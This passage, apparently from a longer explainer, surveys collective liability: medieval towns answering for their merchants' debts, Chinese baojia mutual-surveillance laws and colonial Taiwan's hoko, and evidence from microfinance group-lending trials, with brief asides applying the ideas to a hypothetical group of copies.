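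Towns also tried to recover the money from the merchant who had defaulted. Under the charters of Pontefract (1194), Leeds (1208) and Great Yarmouth (1272), he had to compensate any fellow townsman whose goods had been seized because of him. If he refused, he lost his property and his place in the town. Some English boroughs paid the foreign lender themselves and then claimed twice the amount from the debtor.

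### Why did the system decline?

Greif (2002), in *Institutions and Impersonal Exchange*, argues that the system helped to destroy itself by encouraging trade, which made towns larger and more numerous and made it harder to know who belonged where. People who lived just outside an English town could pose as townsmen, cheat a stranger, and go home, outside the town court's jurisdiction.

A case at the St Ives fair in 1275 shows how confusing shared liability could become. The court summoned some merchants from Leicester over the debt of one Thomas Coventry, and they swore that he had never belonged to their town. Thomas then turned up, admitted that he did come from Leicester, and sued his accusers for damages. The accusers replied that they were Londoners and that London was exempt from the court's authority.

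English merchants could avoid such disputes by registering a debt with the royal chancery, which placed it under the common law. Registration was expensive, and few merchants used it while the old system worked. The rolls contain one such debt for 1257, four for 1269 and 43 for 1271. These numbers are small, and merchants may have had other reasons to register.

In Italy, debtors were fleeing their own towns. Between 1254 and 1298 Florence made at least twelve treaties with other towns that allowed each side to arrest merchants who had fled from the other. Without such a treaty, a town could lose trade because of a merchant it could no longer punish.

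The costs also fell unevenly within each town. A rich merchant could borrow on his own name and property, so he gained little from his town's guarantee, but he had goods abroad that foreigners could seize for somebody else's debt. A poorer merchant relied on the guarantee and had less to lose. Greif therefore expects that rich merchants and large cities were the first to want to leave the system. London's merchants were exempt as early as the 1130s, though the city kept the right to seize other people's goods. In Florence, wealthy merchants gained power in the second half of the thirteenth century, and in 1279 Florence, Venice, Genoa and many other Italian cities agreed to abolish the system.

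England limited community responsibility for debt in the first Statute of Westminster (1275). The Statute of Acton Burnell (1283) stated that merchants were becoming poorer because they had no quick way to recover loans. Parliament and the Crown then built up a system in which royal officials could recover debts from the debtor's own property and imprison him.

The 1275 ban on seizing one merchant's goods for a fellow townsman's debt took effect slowly at best. The king's charters to Rhuddlan in 1284 and Blakewell in 1286 still allowed such seizures, and 55 of the London mayor's 159 economic letters from 1360 to 1370 reflect the old practice.

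Masten and Prufer (2014) explain the change differently. They argue that courts weaken a community's own enforcement, and that better ships and other changes in the cost and risk of long-distance trade led merchants to make different kinds of deals, which favoured state courts. This explanation doesn't depend on towns having grown too large for their members to know one another. Both accounts could be partly right, since the English records show false claims of membership but not how much of the decline those claims caused.

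### Was it the towns that enforced the debts?

The most detailed criticism concerns the Champagne fairs, the leading market of thirteenth-century Europe, held six times a year in four towns. Greif treats them as an important example of his system. He holds that the authorities left visiting merchants under the laws of their own communities, and he cites rules of 1260 that allowed the fairs to exclude a defaulter's compatriots if their home courts would not make him pay.

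Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, find that the counts of Champagne ran their own courts, which competed with town and church courts for merchants' cases. Only the Italians and Provençals ever had consuls with any powers at the fairs. The first of these consuls date from 1245–46, about sixty years after the fairs became important, and they could settle disputes only within their own group. Flemish merchants, who were among the most important customers, never had a community court there.

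The fairs also did not need group penalties to grow. Edwards and Ogilvie find only two threats to ban a whole group before 1260, one backing a loan to the countess of Flanders and the other concerning a robbery in Italy. For some eighty years the fairs flourished with no known ban over an ordinary merchant's debt. They suggest that merchants paid because the courts could seize a defaulter's goods if he came back, and staying away for good meant losing the best market in Europe.

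Greif objects to this explanation in his book because excluding one man doesn't deter him if he is about to retire, or if he can send an agent or a relative in his place. The objection is fair in theory, but eighty years of growth suggest that the problem was manageable at Champagne, perhaps because most merchants had many profitable years ahead of them.

After 1260 the fairs did threaten whole groups, but slowly. The wardens, who were the count's officials, had to write at least three letters before they could threaten a ban. London put them off for seven years, and merchants from Cahors attended in 1264 despite a ban. In 1299 the wardens asked the mayor of London to arrest a Florentine who owed money to a merchant from Prato. When the mayor decided there was no debt, the wardens threatened to ban London's merchants, not Florence's.

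Edwards and Ogilvie take this as proof that the penalty fell on people under a court that had failed to act, whatever community the debtor came from. This differs from Greif's description, but the incentive is much the same, because the mayor risked his own merchants' trade by refusing to act. Applied to East-2, the London rule would put pressure on whoever had power over it, such as the company that ran its hardware, while Greif's rule would put pressure on the other copies.

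Greif's *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), a reply to an earlier paper by Edwards and Ogilvie, defends his work on the Maghribi traders but doesn't settle the argument about Champagne.

Boerner and Ritschl (2002), in *Individual enforcement of collective liability in premodern Europe*, point out that in Germany and Italy the individual creditor had to bring the case, and that reprisals were part of the ordinary public legal system. They add in *Communal Responsibility and the Coexistence of Money and Credit Under Anonymous Matching* (2011) that a creditor normally had to prove his debt and show that he had already tried the debtor's own court. On this view, shared liability was a last resort that made individual lawsuits effective. Greif's model also starts with a complaint from the individual lender, so the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis.

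They disagree more about the decline. Boerner and Ritschl find that the system lasted for centuries on the Continent, in places until the seventeenth or even eighteenth century, as cities refined it through treaties. If growing trade undermined it, the busy cities of Germany should have been among the first to give it up. Greif argues that they tried to, but had no strong state to replace it. Creditors there hired feudal lords to attack the debtor's town, and Frankfurt alone was involved in at least 229 such feuds between 1380 and 1433. The system's survival therefore doesn't refute Greif, but it suggests that a strong king mattered at least as much as the size of towns.

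### Whom did it serve?

Medieval sources usually mention community responsibility as a nuisance. Boerner and Ritschl report frequent violent seizures, and merchants soon avoided places that were notorious for them. Visitors to the Frankfurt fairs had a privilege that protected them from seizure for debts owed elsewhere in the Holy Roman Empire, so one of the busiest markets in Germany attracted business partly by limiting the system. These complaints don't prove that trade would have been better off without it, because merchants had less reason to write about loans that borrowers repaid for fear of seizure.

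Rulers also used shared liability for their own purposes. *Prison bound?*, a study of Dordrecht in Holland around 1300, finds that the town's travelling citizens served as security for their ruler's loans and suffered reprisals as a result. They could neither monitor nor discipline the ruler, so the penalty could not have worked as Greif describes.

Sheilagh Ogilvie is similarly critical of privileges for particular groups, arguing in *Medieval Champagne Fairs* that the fairs prospered while rulers protected all merchants and declined when rulers favoured some over others. In *Social capital and collusion*, Dessì and Ogilvie argue that merchant guilds, which were associations of traders with special rights, used their close ties to collude with rulers at the expense of everyone else. Their argument is about guilds rather than the liability rule, but the two overlapped, since guilds often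 handled disputes between towns. Bargaining power also explains London's position, exempt from seizure but free to seize, better than the needs of trade do.

The town's guarantee could also encourage bad loans, a weakness that Greif's model leaves out by assuming that a defaulter can always pay the fine. Suppose a Barton merchant who owns only 40 shillings borrows 100 for a voyage that is equally likely to bring back 200 shillings or nothing. If it succeeds, he repays 110 and keeps 90. If it fails, he loses his 40. On average he gains 25 shillings, although the voyage brings back only 100 on average and costs 110 to finance. The lender doesn't mind, because Barton will pay whatever the merchant can't.

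Boerner and Ritschl (2008), in *The Economic History of Sovereignty*, argue that town-wide liability encouraged merchants to take too much risk, because it insured their creditors without charging the merchants a premium or monitoring them properly. They think this helps explain the rise of the business partnership, in which a few partners, at first mostly relatives, were each liable for all the firm's debts. Partners knew one another's affairs, and their contracts commonly ran for six to twelve years before they drew up accounts and decided whether to continue. The Fuggers of Augsburg rewrote their contract every six years.

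## What happened when Chinese governments made households answer for one another?

On and off from the fourth century BCE to the twentieth century, Chinese governments put neighbouring households into small groups and punished them for failing to report one another's crimes. Merchant towns and business partners had trade to protect when they answered for one another, but these neighbours usually had nothing to gain from the duty. They had to denounce an offender, ideally before any official knew of the crime, whereas an English tithing had to bring an accused man to court.

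The best-known version is the *baojia*, which takes its name from two of its units and dates from the 1070s. Officials used it at different times to catch thieves, train soldiers, collect taxes and count people.

### Shang Yang's groups of five and ten

Shang Yang was chief minister of Qin, a state in what is now north-western China, until his execution in 338 BCE. Qin was at war with its neighbours for much of this period and had conquered them all by 221 BCE.

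More than two centuries after Shang Yang's reforms, the historian Sima Qian wrote that Shang Yang had ordered people into groups of ten and five to supervise one another (translated in Wang 2021, *The Basic Unit of an Empire*). By his account, anyone who failed to report an offence was to be cut in two at the waist. Hiding an offender carried the penalty for surrendering to the enemy, and informers earned the same reward as a soldier who cut off an enemy's head. Such soldiers earned ranks that brought land, slaves and the right to redeem some punishments (Pines 2024, *Shang Yang and The Book of Lord Shang*).

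Shang Yang's followers defended the policy in the *Book of Lord Shang*. They reasoned that if punishments were heavy and people had to answer for one another, nobody would dare to break the law and the state would have nobody to punish. They wanted officials to answer for one another too, and a man who denounced a negligent superior would take over his post, rank and land.

Pines thinks Sima Qian's biography of Shang Yang contains legends but is not pure fiction, since excavated documents confirm some of its details. The *Han Feizi*, a collection of political essays from the third century BCE, also credits Shang Yang with the groups of ten and five. He probably didn't invent them, though, since Wang dates Qin's groups of five to 375 BCE, about twenty years before Shang Yang's reforms. Wang argues that these groups helped the state draw peasants away from the noble families who controlled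 them.

### What the excavated laws show

Archaeologists have found Qin and early Han laws written on bamboo and wooden slips, mostly from the third and early second centuries BCE. Wang compares these laws with Sima Qian's account, and the two sources agree much more on the principle of mutual responsibility than on the penalties.

| | Sima Qian's account | Excavated laws |
|---|---|---|
| Size of group | Ten and five | Five neighbouring households; groups of ten appear only four times, nearly always in military matters |
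| Penalty for silence | Cutting in two at the waist | Usually a fine on each household |
| Benefit of informing | The reward for an enemy's head | Freedom from liability, and sometimes gold |

One Qin law punished people who lied about their age to escape service to the state. The liar owed two suits of armour, and the village head and elder each owed one if they hadn't reported him. Each household in his group owed a shield, and all of them faced banishment. Another manuscript gives the price of a shield as 384 cash, which a debtor to the state could work off at 8 cash a day, so each household's fine equalled 48 days' labour.

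The laws also took some account of what neighbours could have known. If a murderer broke into a house and the victim cried out, neighbours who were away from home were not liable for failing to help. The village head and elder were liable even if they were away, because watching the village was their job.

Some offences carried much heavier penalties. Neighbours who knew that someone was lodging rebels and kept quiet could be sentenced to convict labour. The law condemned a rebel's parents, wife, children and siblings to death unless they denounced the plot in time or caught all the plotters. Sima Qian may have described the harshest cases as if they were the general rule, or Qin may have softened its laws in the century after Shang Yang, and the slips are too late to show which.

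People could generally escape liability by denouncing the offender. Under an early Han law, counterfeiting coins carried the death penalty. Members of the counterfeiter's household who kept quiet paid twelve *liang* of gold (about 190 grams), and each silent neighbour in the group paid four. Anyone who denounced even some of the culprits paid nothing.

The mother in Dillbary's example, who could lose her home by reporting her son, would have been safe under this rule. East-1 could also escape liability by reporting East-2 before the shipping firm complained. But the rule helps only people who know about the crime, and it rewards them for being first to accuse.

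### From militia to tax register

Wang Anshi, a Song dynasty minister, introduced the baojia in 1070, partly to save money on a large professional army. Every household with at least two adult men had to provide one for the local guard. Five men from each group of fifty households patrolled at night, and the government later drilled guardsmen in archery and other skills. By 1081 it was training about 690,000 men around the capital and along the northern frontier.

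The Ming dynasty relied mainly on a different system, the *lijia*, to collect taxes. The Qing, who ruled from 1644 to 1912, revived the baojia to find robbers and fugitives.

| System | Households in a unit | Heads | Records | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song baojia, 1070 | 10, 50 and 500 | One for each smaller unit, two for the largest | A board listing each group's households | Neighbours who knew of a serious crime and kept quiet |
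| Ming lijia, 1381 | 110 | The ten richest households took turns | A register revised every ten years | Neighbours often had to make up unpaid taxes |
| Qing baojia, 1644–1708 | 10, 100 and 1,000 | One for each unit | A stamped placard for every door, listing the people inside | Nine neighbours and their heads, if they failed to report a hidden criminal |

The Song rules barred people from denouncing their neighbours for most minor matters. Liability usually depended on knowing about the crime, but if a household sheltered three or more robbers for three days, its neighbours were punishable even if they had noticed nothing. In 1073 the government cut the units to 5, 25 and 250 households, and it soon had the groups collecting taxes as well.

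The militia was unpopular. Officials told the emperor that some men near the capital had cut off their own fingers to avoid service. Sima Guang complained that officers extorted money from the guardsmen and that some of the men trained to catch bandits became bandits themselves. He was Wang Anshi's chief opponent, so he was not a neutral witness. Sima's government stopped the regular drills after the emperor died in 1085.

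Under the Qing, baojia shifted from policing to registration. From 1741 the court used baojia records to report the population each year, and in 1772 it abolished the old tax count of adult men. During the rebellions of the mid-nineteenth century, officials and local gentry again used the groups to raise militias and money.

### Why the Qing registers were false

In 1775 the Qianlong emperor complained that Yingcheng, a county in Hubei, kept reporting a population increase of exactly eight people a year. Someone was evidently copying the previous year's figure.

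The historian Hsiao Kung-chuan, in *Rural Control in Nineteenth Century China*, rejected the idea, popular with some Western writers, that Chinese villagers governed themselves. In the longer study he published in 1960, he described how badly the baojia worked:

- Clerks copied old registers or made up new ones, and charged villagers for the placards. Households left people out to avoid taxes and labour service.
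- Respectable villagers refused to serve as heads. The job took time, exposed them to demands for money from the magistrate's staff, and could bring revenge from anyone they reported. It often went to poor men whom nobody obeyed, or to men who used it to extort money.
- Degree-holders and rich landowners didn't want a commoner to inspect their homes. The rules of 1757 required them to register, but few heads could make them do it.

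A head had to certify every month that nothing was wrong. If he reported a bandit, the bandit's friends might burn down his house. He faced punishment for a false certificate only if the magistrate checked, and a magistrate could check very little. A county of 250,000 people would have about 50,000 households and so about 5,550 heads. A magistrate who questioned ten heads a day would need a year and a half to see them all once.

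The historian Wen Juntian judged the Qing baojia very successful, but he relied largely on the regulations and on what people wrote about them. Most historians who have studied how officials applied the system agree with Hsiao.

Levinson's argument relies on what a group knows about its members, but the Qing state got its information about the groups from the groups themselves, so it could rarely tell when they were lying. A register of copies would have the same weakness if the clan kept it, since East-2 could leave a new copy off the list.

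### Police and households in colonial Taiwan

Japan took Taiwan from the Qing in 1895. In 1898, after a series of attacks on the Japanese, the colonial government revived the baojia under its Japanese name, *hoko*. Frog in Well's *The Use of Collective Responsibility* (2010) points out that mutual policing was already familiar to the Japanese, whose own rulers had used it to find hidden Christians.

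About ten households formed a *ko*, and about ten *ko* formed a *ho*. The heads were unpaid Taiwanese. According to the Taipei Times (2020), the groups watched their members, reported strangers and infectious diseases, tried to reform opium smokers, and helped collect taxes. When a court convicted someone of a serious crime, the authorities fined the other households in that person's *ko* for "negligence".

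Historians usually judge this version effective, for reasons that correspond closely to the Qing failures. The police supervised the heads and could check what they reported. By the 1920s there was about one policeman for every 500 to 600 Taiwanese, or roughly one for each *ho*. The government also had independent records from a farmland survey, completed by 1904, which found far more land than the old tax registers listed, and from a full census in 1905. It also won over local elites, partly by giving cooperative men profitable licences in the opium and salt trades.

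The hoko also helped with public health. In the early 1900s bubonic plague killed about 2,000 people a year in Taiwan, with peaks of around 3,300 in 1901 and 1904, according to the Taipei Times (2021). Takagi Tomoe, who took charge of the sanitary police in 1904, brought the hoko into their work, and they helped catch rats and report the sick. Plague had disappeared by 1918. Quarantine and better sanitation must have contributed, so we can't tell how much making neighbours liable helped.

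The same problem applies to public order. By the government's own count, its forces killed nearly 12,000 alleged bandits between 1898 and 1902, and the survivors would have had good reason to keep quiet even without the hoko. Frog in a Well reports no known similar system in colonial Korea, which Japan also controlled with a large police force. So the police may have mattered more than the groups, although the groups probably made policing cheaper.

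Japanese officials later tried to repeat the success in Manchukuo, the state they set up in north-eastern China. Endo writes in *The Spirit and Actual Enforcement of the Baojia System in Manchukuo* that the attempt began in 1933 and aimed to keep peace and order. Historians generally consider the Manchukuo system less successful than the Taiwanese one, and they consider the Chinese Republic's attempt to revive the baojia a failure.

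### Duties that people chose

Groups like these could also be voluntary. In 1076, while Wang Anshi's guards were drilling, the scholar Lü Dajun drew up a *community compact* for his home district of Lantian, which anyone could join or leave. Members promised to correct one another's faults and help one another after fires, thefts and illness. They recorded offences in a book, charged small fines, and expelled people who wouldn't reform.

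A baojia household couldn't choose its neighbours, expel a dangerous one or leave its group without moving house, and registering honestly mostly brought it more taxes. Members of the Lantian compact received help in return for accepting supervision. But the compact seems to have had little effect beyond Lantian in Lü's lifetime, and respectable people were probably the most willing to join it. Later officials made compacts compulsory and used them for moral lectures, which many villagers treated as a formality.

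Oaths could also bind people who had never sworn them. In texts from the fifth century BCE, men swore to seize and hand over any kinsman who broke the agreement, and called on the spirits of dead rulers to destroy the swearers' own lineage if they failed. One curse would have left the oath-breaker without descendants. Williams considers these texts the earliest references to collective punishment in a Chinese legal context.

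### The cost to innocent people

In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia article *Shang Yang*, Sima Qian claimed that the reforms left Qin's people well off, its towns orderly, and its commoners brave in the duke's battles but "cowardly in private feuds". He doesn't say how many of them were punished for crimes they knew nothing about.

The excavated documents show some of the harm this did. When a man committed a serious crime, the state usually seized his wife, young children and property as well. Wang describes an order about couples convicted of theft in the newly conquered east. After a governor warned that an infant would die if officials transported it separately, officials decided that children under eight should go to relatives and that older ones should be sent away. A wife who denounced her husband first could escape seizure and keep the clothes, household goods and slaves from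 her dowry, which gave her a strong reason to accuse him whether or not she was sure.

In 179 BCE Emperor Wen of the Han dynasty ordered an end to the laws on seizing families and other collective punishments, though historians doubt how far the punishments stopped. In colonial Taiwan, the hoko applied to the Chinese population but not to Japanese residents. Taiwanese campaigners petitioned the Japanese parliament to abolish it in 1921, and the government did so in June 1945.

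False accusations could also ruin people who had no part in a crime. A Qin man named Jiang was accused of helping to steal an ox, and an official forced him to confess. The court had him tattooed and sentenced him to hard labour, seized his wife and children, and fined other people who were liable for failing to report him. When a new investigation cleared him, the judges ordered the government to return the fines and to buy back his wife and children if it had already sold them.

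## What does group lending show about people who guarantee one another's debts?

Under *joint liability*, a few people without collateral borrow together, and if one doesn't repay, the others must cover the debt or lose access to future loans. Unlike households in a baojia, the borrowers usually choose one another, and each gets a loan that a bank might otherwise refuse. The best-known lender of this kind is the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, which shared the 2006 Nobel Peace Prize with its founder, Muhammad Yunus.

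Group loans also allow a cleaner test of shared liability than tithings or merchant towns do, because a lender can remove the liability from some groups at random, keep it for others, and compare how many people repay.

### How a group loan works

*Group versus individual liability* (Giné and Karlan, 2014) describes how the Green Bank of Caraga, a rural bank in the Philippines, lent to women with small businesses. Between 15 and 30 women from one community formed a "centre" and divided themselves into groups of five. A first loan was at most 5,000 pesos (about $90), at 2.5 per cent interest a month, and the women repaid it in weekly instalments at a compulsory meeting. If one woman couldn't pay, the other four in her group owed the money. If they didn't pay either, the whole centre owed it. Women who repaid on time could borrow more.

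Lending to people without collateral is difficult because they have little to lose by defaulting. Economists have offered three main explanations of how joint liability might help. The numbers below are invented, except those from the field studies.

### Watching a partner's business

The economist Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1990 that joint liability can lead borrowers to choose safer investments. Suppose a market stall has a nine in ten chance of bringing in 150, a trading trip has an even chance of bringing in 190, and either brings in nothing if it fails. A borrower who succeeds repays 110, and one who fails repays nothing. The stall leaves her 36 on average and the trip leaves her 40, so she chooses the trip, although the lender then gets its money back only half the time.

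Now suppose a successful borrower must also pay 40 if her partner fails. Two women with stalls each expect to keep 32.40, while two women who go on trips each expect to keep 30, so they would agree to run stalls. But if one secretly went on a trip, she would gain 5.60 and her partner would lose 14.40, so the partner has a good reason to check what she is doing with the money.

### Paying for a partner who can't

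A borrower may also refuse to repay even though she has the money. In 1995 the economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate pointed out that her neighbours can punish her in ways that a lender can't. Suppose she owes 100, and losing access to future loans would cost her 80. She won't repay an individual loan. Under joint liability, her default would also anger the partner who has to pay for her. If she would lose another 30 in help and goodwill, defaulting would cost her 110, so she would repay.

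Besley and Coate also saw that joint liability could reduce repayment. Suppose two women owe 100 each, access to future loans is worth 150 to each of them, and one woman's business fails. If the other were liable only for her own debt, she would pay 100 to keep her access. If she has to pay both debts, she would owe 200, which is more than the access is worth to her, so she pays nothing and the lender loses 200 instead of 100.

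In India, a Muslim organisation issued a fatwa that made Muslims default on their small loans. Giné and Karlan summarise a study of borrowers who had loans through several groups. These borrowers tended to default in the groups with more Muslims, where covering the missing payments would have cost the most. About 80 per cent of the groups repaid either everything or nothing, but only 20 per cent of the neighbourhoods did. This suggests that liability within the group mattered, not only the mood of the neighbourhood.

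Nora's copies could face the same choice. If four of them had a joint loan and three stopped paying, the fourth would owe all four shares and might decide to pay none.

### Why safe borrowers pair up

Ghatak (1999), in *Group lending, local information and peer selection*, looks at how people choose their partners before they borrow. The lender can't tell safe borrowers from risky ones, but the borrowers know one another. Suppose safe borrowers repay 90 per cent of the time and risky ones 60 per cent, and a successful borrower pays 20 if her partner fails. She pays only when she succeeds and her partner doesn't, so her guarantee costs her

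20 × *p* × (1 − *q*)

on average, where *p* is her own chance of success and *q* is her partner's.

| Borrower | Cost with a safe partner | Cost with a risky partner | Value of having the safe partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.80 | 7.20 | 5.40 |
| Risky | 1.20 | 4.80 | 3.60 |

Everyone would like a safe partner. A risky woman would pay up to 3.60 to get one, but a safe woman would want at least 5.40 to accept a risky partner. No deal is possible, so the safe women pair up and the risky women are left with one another. A safe borrower values a good partner more because she more often has money when her partner can't repay, and so more often has to cover the debt.

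The sorting gives safe borrowers a discount, even though the lender offers everyone the same contract and never learns who is safe. Suppose half the borrowers are safe and the lender must recover an average of 100 per loan. With individual loans, it must ask each borrower for about 133 because some will default. Safe borrowers then repay 120 on average and risky ones 80. With joint liability, it can ask for about 129, and safe borrowers repay about 118 on average and risky ones about 82, including payments for their partners. A safe borrower whose business brings in 140 on average, and who could earn 21 doing something else, would refuse the individual loan, which leaves her 20, but accept the group loan, which leaves her about 22.

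A larger payment for a partner's failure would increase the discount, but the payment can't exceed the borrower's own repayment. *Joint Liability Lending and the Peer Selection Effect*, by Gangopadhyay, Ghatak and Lensink, added this limit to a later version of Ghatak's model. Without it, a successful borrower could save money by paying her failed partner's debt and telling the lender that both had succeeded.

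The kind of penalty also affects who pairs with whom. Ahlin (2020), in *Group lending, matching patterns, and the mystery of microcredit*, discusses models in which partners lose future loans if both of them fail. If those loans are worth 100 to each woman, a safe partner is worth another 3 to a safe borrower and another 12 to a risky one, who more often depends on her partner's success to keep her access to loans. In the example above, a risky woman could then outbid a safe one, and mixed pairs would form.

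Copies of one person would start with the same character, so a clan of copies would already group similar borrowers together. Members of an honest clan could guarantee one another cheaply because they would less often have to cover one another's defaults. A lender that offered every clan the same contract would therefore in effect charge the honest clan less, but this discount would be reliable only while the copies stayed alike.

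### Do groups sort themselves?

In Ghatak's model, partners' luck is independent. Ahlin shows that borrowers gain if their bad years coincide, because a woman whose partner fails has usually failed too and pays nothing. If two risky borrowers each succeed 60 per cent of the time, independently of each other, each has a 24 per cent chance of succeeding while the other fails, and expects to pay 4.80 for her partner. If both instead depend on the same rain, they might succeed 90 per cent of the time in a wet year and 30 per cent in a dry one. When wet and dry years are equally common, each still succeeds 60 per cent of the time overall, but the chance that she succeeds while her partner fails drops to 15 per cent. She then expects to pay only 3, and the lender collects 1.80 less from her.

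Ahlin tested both predictions on borrowers from Thailand's Bank for Agriculture and Agricultural Cooperatives, a state bank whose customers mostly formed their own groups. In a 2000 survey, borrowers estimated what they would earn in a good year, in a bad year and on average, which gave a rough measure of each person's risk. In the 36 villages where the survey covered more than one group, Ahlin compared the actual groups with every other way of dividing the same people. If people had joined groups at random, members of the actual groups would on average have been more alike than those in half of the alternatives.

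Members of borrowing groups were more alike in their chance of a good year than members of 57 per cent of alternative groupings, and on another measure of risk more alike than 63 per cent. Their bad years also coincided more than chance would predict, though the evidence for this is weaker. But their occupations were more varied than chance would predict. Ahlin suggests that the bank may have encouraged a mix of occupations, while borrowers chose partners who were like them in ways the bank couldn't see.

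People did sort themselves by risk, but much less than the theory predicts. Ahlin estimates that the sorting gave a noticeably safer borrower an interest discount of between slightly below zero and 2.5 percentage points, compared with 27.5 points under perfect sorting. The survey can't show whether people chose partners for their safety, joined with friends who happened to be similar, or became similar after joining, but the safe borrower gets the discount in all these cases.

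In *Using Repayment Data to Test Across Models of Joint Liability Lending* (2002), Ahlin and Townsend compared the theories using data from 262 of the same bank's groups and 2,880 households. Besley and Coate's model fitted the poorer, more rural region best, while data from the richer region near Bangkok supported Stiglitz's and Ghatak's models. In their 2006 version, groups repaid better where local sanctions were stronger and members' incomes rose and fell together, and worse where the liability was heavier or members had closer social ties.

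*Microfinance in Rural and Urban Thailand*, which uses data from a different programme, the Village Fund, also finds worse repayment under heavier liability, but it finds that groups with strong ties repaid better. Both this study and Ahlin and Townsend's compare existing groups, so neither can rule out that lenders demanded heavier guarantees where they expected trouble. Close ties could also either help or hurt repayment, since friends can easily notice a default but find it hard to punish one.

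### What happened when lenders changed the rule

The Green Bank ran the cleanest test of group liability, on the island of Leyte. Between August 2004 and May 2005, it converted 80 randomly chosen centres to individual liability and kept group liability in 89 others. Women in the converted centres were no longer liable for one another's debts, but they still met every week and repaid in front of everyone. Some groups clapped when bank staff announced the change.

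The existing members had chosen their partners under the old rule, so Giné and Karlan could test whether shared liability still mattered once groups had formed. Default didn't rise over nearly three years. The share of loan balances unpaid on the due date changed by −0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of 0.2. The estimate for the share of loans with anything still unpaid a month later is less precise. Its margin of error is 2.2 points against an average of 3.1 per cent, so Giné and Karlan could have missed a moderate increase in late loans.

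Women who joined after the change were no more likely to default either. Converted centres attracted more new clients and were less likely to close. But the average loan was smaller, so the bank did not lend significantly more in total.

The women watched one another less after their centres dropped joint liability. They knew less about how many payments others had missed, and newer members were about six percentage points worse at predicting who would miss one. Joint liability seems to have encouraged monitoring, as the theories predict, but the extra monitoring had no measurable effect on repayment. The exception was women with weak ties to the rest of their centre, who defaulted more after the change.

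The bank then ran a trial in areas where it had not lent before. It randomly assigned 124 villages to group liability, individual liability, or group liability for the first loan only. Repayment was about the same under all three. However, the bank opened centres in only 68 of the villages. Loan officers seemed less willing to enter villages where nobody would guarantee the loans, so the trial doesn't show how people in the villages they avoided would have behaved. Officers also spent about 90 more minutes per week collecting repayments in each centre with individual liability, work that members might otherwise have done.

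Other studies found different effects:

- **India.** According to *Liability Structure in Small-Scale Finance* (2010), a lender called Saath switched from individual to group loans in 2007. Carpena, Cole and colleagues (2013), in the published version, report that the same borrowers were then 11 per cent less likely to miss an instalment and 20 per cent less likely to miss a compulsory savings deposit.
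- **Mongolia.** Attanasio, Augsburg and colleagues (2015), in *The Impacts of Microfinance*, ran a randomised trial with rural women. Group loans led more women to start businesses and raised their households' food consumption, but didn't raise household income. Individual loans had no significant effect on poverty. According to J-PAL's *Group Lending versus Individual Lending in Mongolia*, a summary by a research network that promotes such trials, repayment was similar under both.
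- **Peru.** Karlan (2007), in *Social connections and group banking*, used the fact that the lender FINCA-Peru put its clients into groups in a nearly random way, so some ended up among people who lived near them or shared their culture. These clients repaid and saved more. The study shows that connections help when members are jointly liable, but it doesn't compare joint with individual liability.

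### Why do the results differ?

Some of these lenders changed more than liability. Saath also changed its interest rate, instalment size and payment method, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the guarantee. In Mongolia, individual borrowers had to offer collateral and repaid at a branch. The trials in the Philippines kept the meetings and changed little except the liability, so they are the best evidence about its effect, although they come from one bank that was willing to risk giving up group liability.

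The Leyte centres also had little default to prevent. Giné and Karlan suggest that the women may have known one another well enough to help each other without a formal duty to do so. Monitoring and pressure may matter mainly in a crisis, and the trial's three years may not have included a severe enough crisis.

The Indian fatwa shows that joint liability can do harm in a crisis. Giné and Karlan also describe another Indian case, which shows that group pressure to repay can persist without joint liability. After a mass default in southern India, a lender suspended joint liability and later resumed collecting. Borrowers were more likely to repay if the other members of their group were close to getting a new loan.

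A clan of copies would probably resemble the Leyte centres more than a group of strangers. If East-1 and West-1 would pay a fellow copy's debt out of loyalty, a formal guarantee might change their behaviour very little. It could still matter to the shipping firm, which would have a claim if the loyalty failed.

### Why did lenders keep the meetings?

Many lenders have moved away from joint liability while still gathering borrowers in groups. The Association for Social Advancement in Bangladesh grew quickly by making individual loans at group meetings, and BancoSol in Bolivia converted a large share of its group loans to individual ones. Even the Grameen Bank relaxed its rules so that struggling borrowers could renegotiate their loans without involving their group.

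The shift away from joint liability is hard to measure. In one widely used database, the share of lenders that made only individual loans rose from 25.8 per cent in 2007 to 36.6 per cent in 2009. But the database counts any loan delivered through a group as a group loan, whether or not the members are liable for one another. Some lenders also write joint liability into their contracts but never enforce it.

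Meetings are useful even when borrowers don't guarantee one another's loans. One loan officer can collect from a whole centre at once, and everyone can see who pays. A woman who may need to borrow from her neighbours later has a reason to be seen paying. Giné and Karlan also cite an experiment in which members of groups that met weekly shared more risk and saw more of one another outside meetings than members of groups that met monthly.

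Under a group guarantee, reliable borrowers sometimes have to pay other members' debts, which becomes more frustrating as members' loans become more unequal. Some models predict that richer clients will prefer individual loans because they would have to cover poorer partners' debts more often. Greif made a similar argument about rich merchants.

A bank that has dealt with the same clients for years also learns who repays, and Ahlin argues that it then has less need to rely on their neighbours' knowledge. He therefore thinks joint liability may have been important in opening up these markets even if lenders later dropped it. Giné and Karlan mention another explanation for the change, which is that more lenders now work for profit. A non-profit lender may offer joint liability because it is efficient, while a for-profit lender may prefer individual loans because it then doesn't have to compensate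 borrowers for the risk of repaying someone else's debt.

Some borrowers want to keep the guarantee. Attanasio, Augsburg and De Haas, in *Microcredit contracts, risk diversification and loan take-up*, argue that cautious borrowers may prefer joint liability because a partner's help in a bad year keeps them from losing future loans. They found support for this in the Mongolian trial. In Leyte, existing members of converted centres were more likely to take an extra loan from a competitor if it came with group liability, which suggests that some of them missed the insurance.

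### Pressure and exclusion

Groups can be hard on members who fall behind. In Peru, Karlan found direct evidence that relationships deteriorated after a default. In Leyte, members who left centres that had converted to individual liability were less likely to have been forced out than those who left centres with joint liability. Loan officers had forced out a larger share of them, but fellow members had forced out a smaller share. Giné and Karlan mention other accounts of the limits of joint liability, but describe them as anecdotal.

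The threat of pressure can affect who joins. In Leyte, existing members knew newcomers better under individual liability than under joint liability, although you might expect people who share liability to admit only those they know well. Giné and Karlan think women were reluctant to bring close friends and relatives into a group where they might have to punish them. People outside these friendships may therefore have found it easier to join the centres with joint liability.

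Groups also have a reason to turn away very poor people, who are more likely to need other members to cover their repayments. The evidence that groups did this in these programmes is weak. New clients in the converted centres took smaller loans, which may mean that groups had been turning poorer women away. But these clients reported less trouble repaying than new clients under joint liability did, which suggests that joint liability had mostly kept out reliable borrowers who didn't want to pay for others.

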